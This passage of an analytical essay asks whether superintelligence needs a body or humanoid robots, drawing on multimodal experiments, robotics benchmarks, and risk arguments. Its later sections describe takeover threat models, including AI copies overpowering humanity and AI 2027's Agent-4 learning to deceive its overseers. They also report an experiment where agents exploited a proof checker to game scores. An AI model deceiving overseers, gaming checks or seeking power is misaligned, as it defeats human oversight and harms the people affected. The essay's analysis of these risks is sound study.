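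On 15 general language tests, the models with and without pictures had nearly the same average scores. The researchers also gave them 15 tests of spatial reasoning in words alone, such as following a route or planning how to restack blocks. On these, the largest model with pictures scored 44.25% and its counterpart without pictures scored 39.87%, a difference of about 4.4 percentage points. Size made a much bigger difference, as the largest model without pictures scored almost 25 points higher than the smallest one.

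The gain from pictures didn't grow steadily with model size. It was 3.6 points for the second-smallest pair and only about 1.2 for the fourth and fifth, and in one of the six pairs the pictures didn't help. We therefore can't tell how much difference pictures would make to a model hundreds of times larger.

In the block puzzles, a plan counted as a success only if every move was legal and the blocks ended up in the right place. The largest model succeeded 27.6% of the time with pictures and 21.0% without. But with pictures, more of its plans failed because of an impossible move (882 against 427), and many of these involved picking up a block with another on top of it. Dreyfus and Brooks might say that pictures show where things are but not what you can do with them. A more mundane explanation is that the failed plans made without pictures were more often too short, which gave them fewer chances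 to include an impossible move.

The same team had also trained models on text without pictures or captions, as Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. Again, the models trained with pictures were better at spatial reasoning and about equal on general language, but the team estimates that they needed between 5% and 17% more total computing to predict text as well as the text-only models.

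These experiments don't show whether the gain came from seeing the pictures or only from the information in them, because blank filler removes both. Chalmers expects that a powerful model would do just as well at text tasks if it received a full written description of every picture. Replacing each picture with a detailed description instead of blank filler would test this.

Visual skill also doesn't automatically carry over into words. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers trained models to draw simple images from made-up names for features such as an object's position. One model put the object in the right place in about 97% of its images, but when it had to state the position in words, it was right less often than the 25% expected from guessing. Giving a machine a camera may therefore not make its words any better grounded.

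Nobody seems to have published a matched comparison of this kind for robot data, in which one model can push the blocks around and an otherwise identical model can't. That would test more directly whether learning needs a body. The existing evidence counts against the strong form of that claim, because models have acquired broad language ability without a body. It is compatible with a weaker claim, that some spatial and physical understanding comes more easily to a machine that can see and act.

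### Sensors and feedback

Even if the strong claim were true, it wouldn't require a robot that looks like a person. Harnad's argument requires sensors that connect symbols to things. Brooks's requires sensors, motors and constant feedback, and his robots moved on wheels. In his evolutionary argument, he gives most of the credit to creatures like insects. In the strongest theory Chalmers discusses, bodily processes or movement are part of all thinking, but the theory doesn't specify what kind of body or which movements.

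A computer that runs a greenhouse could meet these requirements. It has thermometers, cameras, pumps and vents. When it opens a vent, it can measure how quickly the air cools and use the result to control the temperature better next time. A humanoid robot that replays a recorded dance with its cameras switched off would not meet them, because nothing that happens around it changes what it does.

### If human concepts need a human body

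The best argument for a human shape starts from the way people understand many abstract things through their bodies, which the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson pointed out in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). For example, we say that prices rise, that spirits sink and that we grasp an idea. A creature that never stood upright or held anything might not have formed these concepts. In *Building Brains for Bodies* (1993), Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein applied this to machines, arguing that a robot needs a humanlike body to develop humanlike ways of representing the world. They planned a humanoid robot called Cog for this reason.

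If they are right, a machine with another kind of body would have a different kind of mind. A machine whose body was a network of ten thousand ocean buoys, for example, might have dozens of concepts for the way currents meet, and find it odd that people connect "up" with "good". These differences alone wouldn't make it less intelligent than people, just as lacking a dog's concepts of smell doesn't make people less intelligent than dogs.

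A machine without a body would be a weaker mind only if the concepts it lacked made it worse at tasks that matter. People often do well without the relevant experience. A male obstetrician can manage a difficult birth, and engineers built sonar without knowing what it is like to be a bat. Current language models also use "prices rise" correctly, although they learned the phrase from people with bodies. A machine that had never read anything by humans would be a better test of Lakoff and Johnson's idea that abstract concepts are built on bodily experience, but it would first have to learn a language we could use to question it.

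A judge can test the machine on tasks where lacking a body seems most likely to be a weakness. The machine and skilled human specialists could each write a letter to someone in chronic pain, choreograph a dance for a particular company and write a guide to kneading dough. Patients, dancers and bakers would compare the results without knowing who produced which. If the machine loses only in a few fields like these, it falls short of Good's standard but could still meet Bostrom's.

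## Deciding whether physical work counts, and whether it takes humanoid robots

A machine could write a better guide to kneading dough than any baker and still be unable to make a loaf. Whether this counts against a claim of superintelligence depends on the definition. The table sorts the main definitions, including two from Metaculus, a forecasting website.

| Definition | Does physical work count? |
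|---|---|
| Good, "intellectual activities" | no |
| Bostrom, "cognitive performance" | no |
| Morris and colleagues, level 5 | no, only non-physical tasks |
| OpenAI's Charter, "most economically valuable work" | yes, if someone pays for it |
| AI Impacts surveys, "every task" | yes |
| Genewein and colleagues, superintelligence | apparently yes |
| Chojecki | optional |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | no |
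| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | yes, one task |

### Definitions that are hard to place

The broad list of tasks that Genewein and colleagues use to define superintelligence seems to include baking and plumbing. They agree that an AI system's means of acting on the world will matter greatly, but they leave predictions about robotics out of their report. The report therefore covers how a system might come to think well enough to meet the definition, but not how it would become able to do physical work.

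Chojecki gives embodiment half the weight of most other axes and makes it optional at every level. For a system that is only software, the weight is zero, so lacking a body doesn't reduce its total score to zero. When the axis counts, its score combines a robot's success rate in the real world, its accident record and how closely its simulated results match its real ones, but falls to zero after one severe injury.

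The two Metaculus questions on general AI seem to offer a way to compare forecasts with and without a robotics requirement. In its early wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* set four conditions for what the site now calls "weakly general" AI: a Turing test, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, school mathematics and the video game Montezuma's Revenge. None of these requires a robot. In the other question, the system must also assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions written for people, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that uses the same rules. The rules require only "appropriate actuators", so two robot arms bolted to a workbench would be enough.

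In autumn 2026, the median forecasts were 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. Robotics may not explain the gap of just over three years, because the second question is also harder in other ways, any of which could account for the later date. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges use text, images and sound to try to expose it as a machine. It must also average 90% on exam questions from many subjects and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.

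Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between a weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median answer is 28.1. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the system that can build the model car. Medians from different questions can't strictly be added, and only 357 people answered this one, compared with about 1,900 for the question about the general system. Still, the order suggests that forecasters don't think capable robots have to come before superintelligence.

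### Missing hardware or missing skill

Whether a machine is "better than humans in every aspect" depends on its body as well as its intelligence. Suppose a system plans operations better than any surgeon, but no existing robot arm is precise enough to carry them out. For surgery, the system meets Bostrom's standard but not the "every aspect" standard. A better arm would let it meet both, even if the system learned nothing new.

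When a machine fails at a physical job, the cause may be a lack of skill or the robot's hardware. A judge can check by having a skilled person steer the same robot by remote control. If the person can do the job, the machine lacks skill. If the person can't either, the robot probably isn't good enough.

Stanford's BEHAVIOR challenge comes close to this test for household chores. AI systems control a simulated robot with a moving base, a torso, two arms and grippers. For the second round, Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* supplies 20,000 recordings of people steering the robot through 100 household tasks, averaging just under six minutes each, so people can do such chores with this body. In the 2025 round, which had 50 tasks, the AI systems mostly failed. The winning team, Robot Learning Collective, fully completed 12.4% of its attempts on the hidden tests. It scored 26% with partial credit,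 which Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* gives for the fraction of a task's sub-goals that the robot reaches. Results for the second round were due on 4 November 2026.

So at least in simulation, these systems fall short because they lack skill. Whether that makes them less intelligent depends on whether motor control counts as thinking. Surgery was hard to classify for the same reason. The contest also provides little evidence about the strongest AI systems of 2026, because the entrants used models made for controlling robots.

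### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots, illustrates the paradox with the "Robot Olympics", a list of chores that the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed as challenges. They include spreading peanut butter, washing a greasy pan and turning socks inside out, none of which seems as demanding as a mathematics olympiad.

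Like Brooks, Moravec appealed to evolution. Natural selection has made seeing and moving so easy for us that we don't notice the skill involved and therefore underestimate how much an engineer has to reproduce before a robot can pick up a sock.

A shortage of data on physical work adds to the problem. People have written down an enormous number of proofs and programs, but they have hardly ever recorded how hard their fingers press when they handle something like a sock. Developers often get robot data by having a person operate the robot remotely and training a neural network to imitate the recordings. As IEEE Spectrum explains, the operator usually can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists and has trouble doing much more with its fingers than opening and closing them. The network therefore learns from demonstrations made with little sense of touch or control of the fingers.

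Physical work also leaves less room for error. Rivière and Denain (2026) point out in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. They give this as a main reason why robots that only move around are already in commercial use, while most robots that handle objects are still in the laboratory. Moravec's remark about mobility is therefore out of date. Cars drive themselves and wheeled robots deliver restaurant meals, but those delivery robots still can't make a pizza from a new recipe.

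### What robots could do in 2026

Rivière and Denain looked for the best robot of any shape at each of fourteen tasks. The table gives some of their results as of February 2026. Many of the success rates come from the companies that make the robots.

| Task | Stage | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| Picking mixed items in a warehouse | commercial use | over 99% reliable, close to human speed |
| Delivering food | pilot use | paying customers, in small areas |
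| Sorting parcels on a conveyor | works in the lab | 95% accurate, a quarter of human speed |
| Folding basic laundry | works in the lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Cleaning a kitchen | serious limits in the lab | parts of the job only |
| Using keys and other small objects | serious limits in the lab | usually 3 to 5 times slower than people |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | early research | a robot holds the planks, a person drives the screws |

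Long jobs are harder partly because each step adds another chance of failure. A robot that gets each step right 90% of the time, and can't recover from an error, will finish a twenty-step job only about 12% of the time. It also matters whether the robot has handled the same objects before. Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door with a key, but Rivière and Denain noticed that it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably trained on that lock. Most demonstrations don't show whether the robot could do the same task with unfamiliar objects.

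Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people. Rivière and Denain say that working 20 hours a day makes up for this, but a robot working those hours matches a person on an eight-hour shift only if it takes at most 2.5 times as long per task. Speed matters less in an empty house, where nobody is waiting for the work to be finished. The reported speeds also need checking. DYNA Robotics had a robot fold more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a success rate of 99.4% and supposedly at 60% of human speed. That is about one napkin every 100 seconds, which would mean a person takes about a minute per napkin, and that seems too slow.

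Few robots could work 20 hours without recharging. The best four-legged ones run for about two hours and wheeled ones for 10 to 20, although wheeled robots have trouble with slopes and rough ground.

Humanoids are still a small share of the robots being built. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 of them in 2025, along with 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms. These are production figures, and some of the robots may end up in research laboratories or showrooms instead of doing a job.

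It is also hard to tell how much of a robot's work is done by a person controlling it remotely. Loki Robotics, whose wheeled cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses, says that many unusual situations needed a human operator. 1X's humanoid Neo does not appear to have been acting on its own when the company showed it watering plants. Anyone buying or evaluating a robot should ask how many times per hour a human intervenes, because a hidden operator's abilities can be mistaken for the robot's.

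### For and against the human shape

People built stairs, door handles and screwdrivers for bodies like their own, so a robot with a similar body can use them without changes to the house. This argument is strongest in homes, where dozens of different chores each take a few minutes a day and there is no room for a separate machine for each. Another argument is that there are many videos of people working, and what they show should transfer most easily to a robot with arms and hands in the same places.

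Rodney Brooks, who also co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, disputes the argument about data. His September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that these robots won't become skilful with their hands, even if investors spend billions on training them. His main reason is that video doesn't capture touch. It shows where fingers go, but not how hard they press or when a glass begins to slip. He calls Elon Musk's vision of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

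Figure's humanoid sorted parcels for an hour in an uncut video. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability, even though flexible cables are hard for robots to handle. Physical Intelligence's robot, which isn't a humanoid, turned a key without any force sensing, so some delicate work is possible without touch. But the company's success rate on the Robot Olympics tasks averaged about 52%, and CATL's robots do one job in a factory. Brooks's claim is about general dexterity, and none of these results shows a robot handling unfamiliar objects as well as a person would. They do suggest that "won't learn" is too strong for single tasks with plenty of practice.

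Legs are a separate problem because a two-legged robot has to keep its balance all the time. A robot twice as tall as another with the same proportions weighs eight times as much, so it does far more damage when it falls. Brooks says engineers still have problems to solve before people can safely be near full-size two-legged robots while they walk. He expects plenty of "humanoid robots" in fifteen years, but thinks they won't look like today's models or like people.

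Cost doesn't settle whether physical work takes humanoid robots. Unitree's small humanoid, the G1, sells for $13,500 and Figure's humanoid for $130,000, while Stretch, a specialised machine that unloads boxes from containers, costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000. Warehouses buy Stretch because it seems to be faster than people at its one job. Rivière and Denain find that the humanoid shape is rarely the best one in industry.

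A superintelligence also wouldn't have to choose one body. Genewein and colleagues expect that an advanced AI could switch between many, including swarms of robots spread over large distances, much as people drive cars and operate cranes. Software has made some progress towards this. SkildAI trains its models in simulation on many robot shapes, and one model can adapt when a robot's motor jams or a limb is missing. If control transfers easily between bodies, copying human movement is less of an advantage.

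### Fitting out a kitchen

Suppose a superintelligent system designs a kitchen for a third-floor flat and orders the parts. A person or a machine then has to do the physical work.

| Step | Best choice in 2026 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the room | person with a laser scanner | it takes minutes, and someone has to open the cupboards |
| Cut and drill the panels | fixed machine | thousands of identical cuts, in a factory |
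| Carry everything upstairs | person | heavy loads and tight corners |
| Remove the old units | person | rusted screws and hidden pipes |
| Assemble the cabinets | fixed machines in a factory, otherwise a person | robots have managed only parts of furniture assembly |
| Fix them to the wall | person | old walls are rarely straight |
| Connect water and electricity | person | cramped spaces, flexible parts and often a licence |
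| Clear up | person | robots have shown only parts of the job |

A humanoid robot isn't the best choice for any of these steps. It would probably become useful first for carrying boxes and holding panels while a fitter screws them in. Better thinking can also replace some of the manual work, because a good designer could remove steps. For example, cabinets that leave the factory assembled and hang on a rail need much less manual work on site.

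The system could still get the kitchen fitted by hiring people for the remaining steps. Many building contractors can't solder a pipe, and their customers don't mind as long as the work gets done. A definition that counts physical work therefore has to specify whether work done by hired people qualifies. If it does, a system with a bank account and a telephone may pass without any robot; otherwise, the system needs machines for all eight steps. The customer would probably accept a definition that allows hiring, but a kitchen fitter who wants to know whether his trade is safe needs one that doesn't.

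### Slow robots as evidence about superintelligence

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require a machine to fold laundry, or a humanoid robot to do the folding. Only a definition that required both would justify concluding that superintelligence must be far off because a humanoid struggles to fold a T-shirt. Nor does a humanoid's backflip show that superintelligence is near, since it isn't evidence that the machine could draft a contract.

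News reports can assume, without arguing for it, that physical work takes humanoid robots. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks". eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the figure to the 12.4% success rate in the BEHAVIOR contest and presents it as a finding about humanoids. The robot in that contest is simulated and has grippers on a moving base, so the figure comes from neither real homes nor walking humanoids. Both publications contrast it with a success rate of 89.4% on RLBench, another robotics benchmark, as if the difference were between labs and homes. But RLBench is also a simulation, and its tasks are mostly much shorter.

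A quick way to expose the assumption is to replace "humanoid" with "any machine" and see whether the argument still works. "Humanoids unload boxes slowly, so machines can't replace warehouse staff" fails this test because Stretch, which isn't a humanoid, unloads them quickly. "No machine can fit a kitchen in an old flat" passes. It is a good objection to the claim that machines already beat people at every task, but not to the narrower claim that they think better.

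## Checking whether the standard arguments assume robots

Most warnings about superintelligence, and most hopes for it, rest on four arguments: that it would improve itself at an explosive rate, that it could overpower everyone else, that it would make the economy grow many times faster, and that people would lose control of it. Someone who pictures a humanoid robot in each argument may dismiss all four because robots are still clumsy.

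Müller (2020) points out in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that AI can consist entirely of software. In the lists below, "(physical)" marks a premise that requires someone or something to act in the physical world.

### The intelligence explosion

Good's argument of 1965 has three premises and an unstated fourth:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
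2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines can design better ones still.
4. Somebody or something builds each new design. (physical, for some designs)

Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. The fourth premise matters because a design improves nothing until it is built. Building a better training method means running a program on existing computers, while building a better chip requires a factory.

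In 2010, Chalmers gave a more careful version of the argument, in which the machine needs only one self-amplifying ability. A system with more of this ability is proportionately better at making systems that have even more of it. Other abilities also increase if they are closely enough connected to it. The machine must therefore excel at AI research, but it can be poor at other things, such as comedy. If the connection is too loose, the process could produce a brilliant AI researcher that doesn't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

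*AI 2027* describes such a loop in software. By September 2027 in the story, a company runs 300,000 copies of a system that thinks about 50 times as fast as people, which is like employing 15 million researchers. Progress in algorithms speeds up only about 50-fold, because limited computing power restricts how many experiments the company can run. Superintelligence follows in December. The milestones all concern coding, AI research or other cognitive work, and none requires a robot. The scenario is a forecast rather than evidence, and its writers say they are very unsure about the speed.

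Ajeya Cotra's test for whether such a loop has closed also doesn't require AI to have physical abilities. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff with its progress slowing by less than 25%. The company in *AI 2027* doesn't pass in June 2027, when losing its human researchers would halve the speed of its research.

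Experiments can limit the loop even when no robots are involved. Suppose people need a year to design the first improved system, and each generation then designs its successor in half the time the previous one took. Ten generations take just under 24 months. If each generation also needs two months of experiments that more thinking can't shorten, ten generations take 44 months. Every later generation takes a little over two months, so progress is still fast but has almost stopped accelerating.

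Genewein and colleagues discuss several physical obstacles of this sort:

- Chips and data centres need investment, supply chains, rare earths and suitable sites. Moving data between chips and memory can also take longer than the calculations themselves.
- Electricity supply has to grow, and data centres also take up land and water.
- Larger experiments take time, even when they run entirely on computers.
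- New concepts may have to come from contact with the world. A model trained only on writing from before Newton would probably not arrive at quantum mechanics, however much of it there was. If AI has to discover new concepts for itself, it must check them against reality, and chemical reactions and heavy objects set the pace. Genewein and colleagues call this the "Embodied Bottleneck".

More efficient programs and higher revenue would ease some of these constraints. Digital researchers would also help with the growing difficulty of research. Keeping up the historical rate of progress in chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, and a developer could increase the number of copies of a digital researcher 20-fold within hours or weeks. But the copies would still have to wait for their experiments. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the obstacles would slow progress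 or stop it. They also make no forecasts about robotics, so their list doesn't show to what extent better robots would help.

Sceptics often combine limits on AI progress, such as computing power, with limits on automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build a factory. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates the two. If both apply, AI spends decades getting a little smarter, automating a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and using the results to get smarter again. In a software-only explosion, the limits on automation matter only afterwards. The argument needs robots only if existing chips aren't enough to reach superintelligence and people can't, or won't, make more.

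### Power without a body

The argument about power needs some physical action, but not necessarily by robots:

1. A system, or a large number of copies working together, has skills that bring power.
2. It uses them for goals that conflict with people's.
3. It gets enough done in the world to prevail over everyone who resists. (physical)

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's chapter on "cognitive superpowers" lists six: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. The list doesn't include dexterity. A machine could have all six and still be very bad at composing music or comforting dying people, so it wouldn't have to outperform humans in virtually all domains.

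Holden Karnofsky argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs with only human-level ability could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He imagines a system that can do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. By his estimate, the computing power used to create the first such system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Without bodies, they could still earn money, recruit people and operate existing machines remotely. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who wanted to bring down our civilisation and could reach us only through the internet, and he thinks we would be right to worry about such people.

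The comparison supports the third premise but assumes the second. Karnofsky explicitly sets aside whether AI systems would turn against people, and he supposes that they would coordinate if they did. Without coordination, some of the copies might help people stop the others. He grants that people could make things harder for the machines by switching off the servers, but he expects a large population of machines to find a way round this. That expectation is a judgement about what clever opponents can do, and he calls his own examples speculative.

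Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the case into six steps: (1) advanced planning systems become feasible; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do; (4) some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways; (5) this grows until humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss is a catastrophe. Carlsmith requires the systems to outperform the best humans only at some tasks that bring significant power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion. Physical means come in at the fifth step, and he doesn't say they have to be robots. He put the probability of all six steps happening by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%.

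Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more confident in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They, too, think a system connected to the internet could get people to act for it. They don't claim to know how it would win, and compare this to playing a top chess program, where you can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat you. But both sides in chess start with the same pieces. A player with a large enough head start can beat the best program, and people start with nearly all the land, factories and weapons. The analogy is strongest if people hand much of this over to AI systems before any conflict, which Karnofsky expects them to do because it is profitable.

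### Software that acts through people

A system that could hire people to fit a kitchen could also hire them for other physical work. Software already gives people instructions on a small scale. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic and Andon Labs, Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. It chose the stock, set the prices, and could ask Andon Labs' staff to restock the shelves for an hourly fee. The shop lost money. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (August 2026), Binder still compared watching Claude run a small store to watching a child with a lemonade stand.

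In that trial, people filled the shelves on request, and Claude had trouble with the business side, which is cognitive work. People can also do the physical part of research. Genewein and colleagues mention a system whose agents compete to propose new uses for existing drugs, and laboratory staff can then test the winning proposals on cells. Binder reports that language models also control some machines directly, running robot arms, flying drones and programming robot dogs.

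In the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra asks about a more extreme scenario, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. The journalist Timothy B. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a whole society this way at least a decade before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He doubts that people would put up with it, and hopes they wouldn't.

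### Who keeps the power stations running

One objection to the idea that AI could cause human extinction is that, without people, it would soon have no electricity. Cotra takes this objection seriously and thinks AI would probably have to become "self-sufficient" first. She defines this milestone as AI being able to keep its own population growing after every human had died, which means that machines would have to run the mines, power plants and chip factories and repair one another. An abstract of Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, gives 5 to 10 years as a plausible time to reach it. In the interview, she says it is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee puts the chance within 20 years below 10%, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

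Lee gives several reasons. Human hands sense touch far better than robot hands do, and a human body can work for decades with the right inputs. A robot isn't worth having if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. Much of the knowledge in chip factories isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. The remaining jobs are also scattered, so if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be there.

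Cotra replies that companies will train AI on the unwritten knowledge because automating those jobs is profitable. Even if everyone vanished at once, as in Lee's example, a system that had worked beside the experts for years would already know some of what they knew. For new problems, she expects AI to read the manuals, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She suspects that software limits today's humanoids more than their bodies do. A superintelligence might also do without large robots by developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule that out, but thinks it could take decades.

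Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people a mostly automated AI civilisation would need. Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee's first guess is tens of millions, though he says he isn't sure.

The objection is much stronger against extinction than against a loss of power. A king who can't bake depends on his bakers but still rules them. The bakers have some leverage because they could all refuse to work, but they would have to notice what was happening and act together. An AI that needed people could have a reason to keep them alive and working without letting them decide anything.

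At the most advanced stage of Ajeya Cotra's scale, people would be worse than useless in any physical contest with a measurable outcome, such as mining ore or sending something into space. Every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they tried. This stage requires an enormous number of machines, but Cotra defines it by what they achieve, so the machines could be any shape.

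### Explosive growth

The argument about growth depends most on physical work:

1. AI can do the cognitive work that people do, at a competitive cost.
2. Machines under its control can do the physical work as well. (physical)
3. Those machines can build more machines, along with the mines, chip factories and power plants they need. (physical)
4. Their owners reinvest much of the output in more capacity.

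Binder uses these premises to argue that physical output could double about once a year, instead of taking decades as it does now. He assumes no new technology and no superintelligence. His calculation requires AI that can do nearly all industrial work, but not AI that can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

Binder uses US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself if workers were just another product. The principle is the same on a farm where 100 tonnes of seed corn yield 200 tonnes a year. If the farmer replants everything, the crop doubles every year. If people eat half of each year's gain, 100 tonnes become 150, and doubling takes about 20 months. Binder gets the same 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. Today people consume about four-fifths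 of what the economy produces, partly because extra factories would have no workers.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, 2025) divides the process into stages. The first stage has AI directing human workers, so the first burst of growth needs no robots. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss a case for much faster growth later.

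| Estimate | What does the physical work | Speed | Needs a human shape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Industrial Explosion*, first stage | people directed by AI | ten times the output within a few years | human workers, no humanoid robots |
| *The Industrial Explosion*, second stage | robots and other machines | capacity copies itself about once a year | no |
| Binder | arms, excavators, cranes, mobile machines | doubles about yearly, or in well under two years with construction delays | no |
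| Davidson and MacAskill | more advanced machines | a case for doubling every week | no |

Doubling every week couldn't last long. Fifty-two doublings multiply output by about 4.5 quadrillion, so natural resources would run short well within a year.

*AI 2027* also has a robot economy, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its writers, expects superintelligent systems to create one within months. According to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez, he imagines turning all the world's car factories into robot factories, much as governments converted civilian industry in wartime. The scenario features humanoids prominently but also includes machine tools and self-driving vehicles. Building humanoids early may make sense because a manufacturer that can mass-produce only a few designs would want one that can do many jobs. The robot economy's growth depends on whether the machines can build more machines before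 they wear out.

Suppose 1,000 machines of assorted shapes can build another 1,000 in a year. If a tenth of the original machines wear out in that time, there are 1,900 at the end of the year, and at that rate the number doubles in about 13 months. If all the original machines wear out, the new ones only replace them and the number doesn't grow. Lee's point about repairs is therefore a more serious objection to explosive growth than a robot's inability to climb stairs.

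Insisting on a human shape would slow growth. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's supply of precision gearboxes, which let small motors move heavy limbs, would currently limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Production of wheeled robots and drones could expand sooner. These forecasts assume human managers and leave out robots that build robots, so they don't refute Kokotajlo, but they show how much machines would have to speed up production.

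Cost is less of a problem. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. Robots in 2026 typically take three to ten times as long as a person to do a task, which would extend this to 18 to 60 weeks, before counting repairs. The robot could still be a good investment if it lasts long enough.

Binder's second premise is more doubtful. He argues that a system able to do every remote job, including animation and mechanical engineering, must already be good at spatial reasoning and real-time control. He adds that people have done skilled work with remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, such as handling radioactive material, so the missing part is a competent controller. Stanford's recordings of people steering a simulated robot through household chores fit this view. But Lee doubts that real robot hands are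 sensitive and durable enough, and the recordings can't resolve that doubt because the robot was simulated.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, presents the main opposing view. As Genewein and colleagues summarise it, AI's effects would be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and would arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a technology can do from how quickly organisations learn to use it. Electric power took about forty years to raise productivity much, partly because factories had to change their layout to benefit. They expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

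Lee has seen something similar with delivery robots. Six years before the interview, Starship had a simple box on wheels that delivered lunches and seemed to work well. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but suspects a mixture of maintenance, engineering work and thin profits.

Binder replies that slow adoption only delays the explosion, and that a delay of a few years hardly matters when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that the delay would be only a few years. Binder calculates how fast an automated economy could grow once it exists, but his tables don't cover how long owners, regulators and customers would take to build one. He also models the start of the build-out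 and finds that electricity generation would take about four years to double, but that model assumes investors rush in from the start.

He has a better answer to the objection that some tasks will resist automation. If people still have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, so production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works if the freed workers can learn the remaining task and live near it. At Lee's mine in Chile, labour could run short much sooner.

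### Losing control

People could lose control of a system that had no physical abilities and had not overpowered anyone. The argument runs:

1. Developers train systems to pursue goals in long, complicated tasks.
2. Some systems end up with goals their developers didn't intend.
3. Such a system is good enough at certain things to stop people from noticing or correcting this.
4. People keep running it and give it important work. (physical, but people do it)

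The third premise requires a system to be good at planning, deceiving people, recognising tests and working with computers. Karnofsky's overview, Cold Takes, lists weaponry, persuasion and, "crucially", quick self-copying among the dangerous abilities. A system could have all these abilities and still be worse at geography than a school pupil.

In *AI 2027*, the problems begin three months before superintelligence with Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. Complete honesty didn't earn the highest scores in training, so Agent-4 learned to look good to its overseers instead. An older AI is supposed to check its work but increasingly can't follow it.

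Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment that shows a mild form of the problem. A group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a fault in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. The agents needed skill in mathematics and programming, and a way to share what they found. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. The researchers think they could have contained it if they had given the objectors a way to impose sanctions or call in a human. Nobody lost control of anything important, but the scores no longer measured what the researchers wanted.

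For the same reason, showing that a machine isn't superintelligent does little to show that people can control it. The machine's dependence on physical infrastructure still helps, since people can cut the power if they discover the problem in time. A robot body would give the machine more ways to act, but the argument doesn't require one.

| Argument | Where the machine must excel | Physical means | Humanoid robots needed? |
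|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion, software only | AI research | existing computers and electricity | no |
| Intelligence explosion, continued | AI research, chip design, experimental science | more chips, energy and laboratories, run by people or machines | no |
| Overpowering humanity | strategy, persuasion, research, making money, or human-level skill in vast numbers | people and existing machines | no |
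| Surviving without people | all work needed to maintain and expand its own infrastructure | mines, power plants, factories and repair machines | no, but machines must replace human hands |
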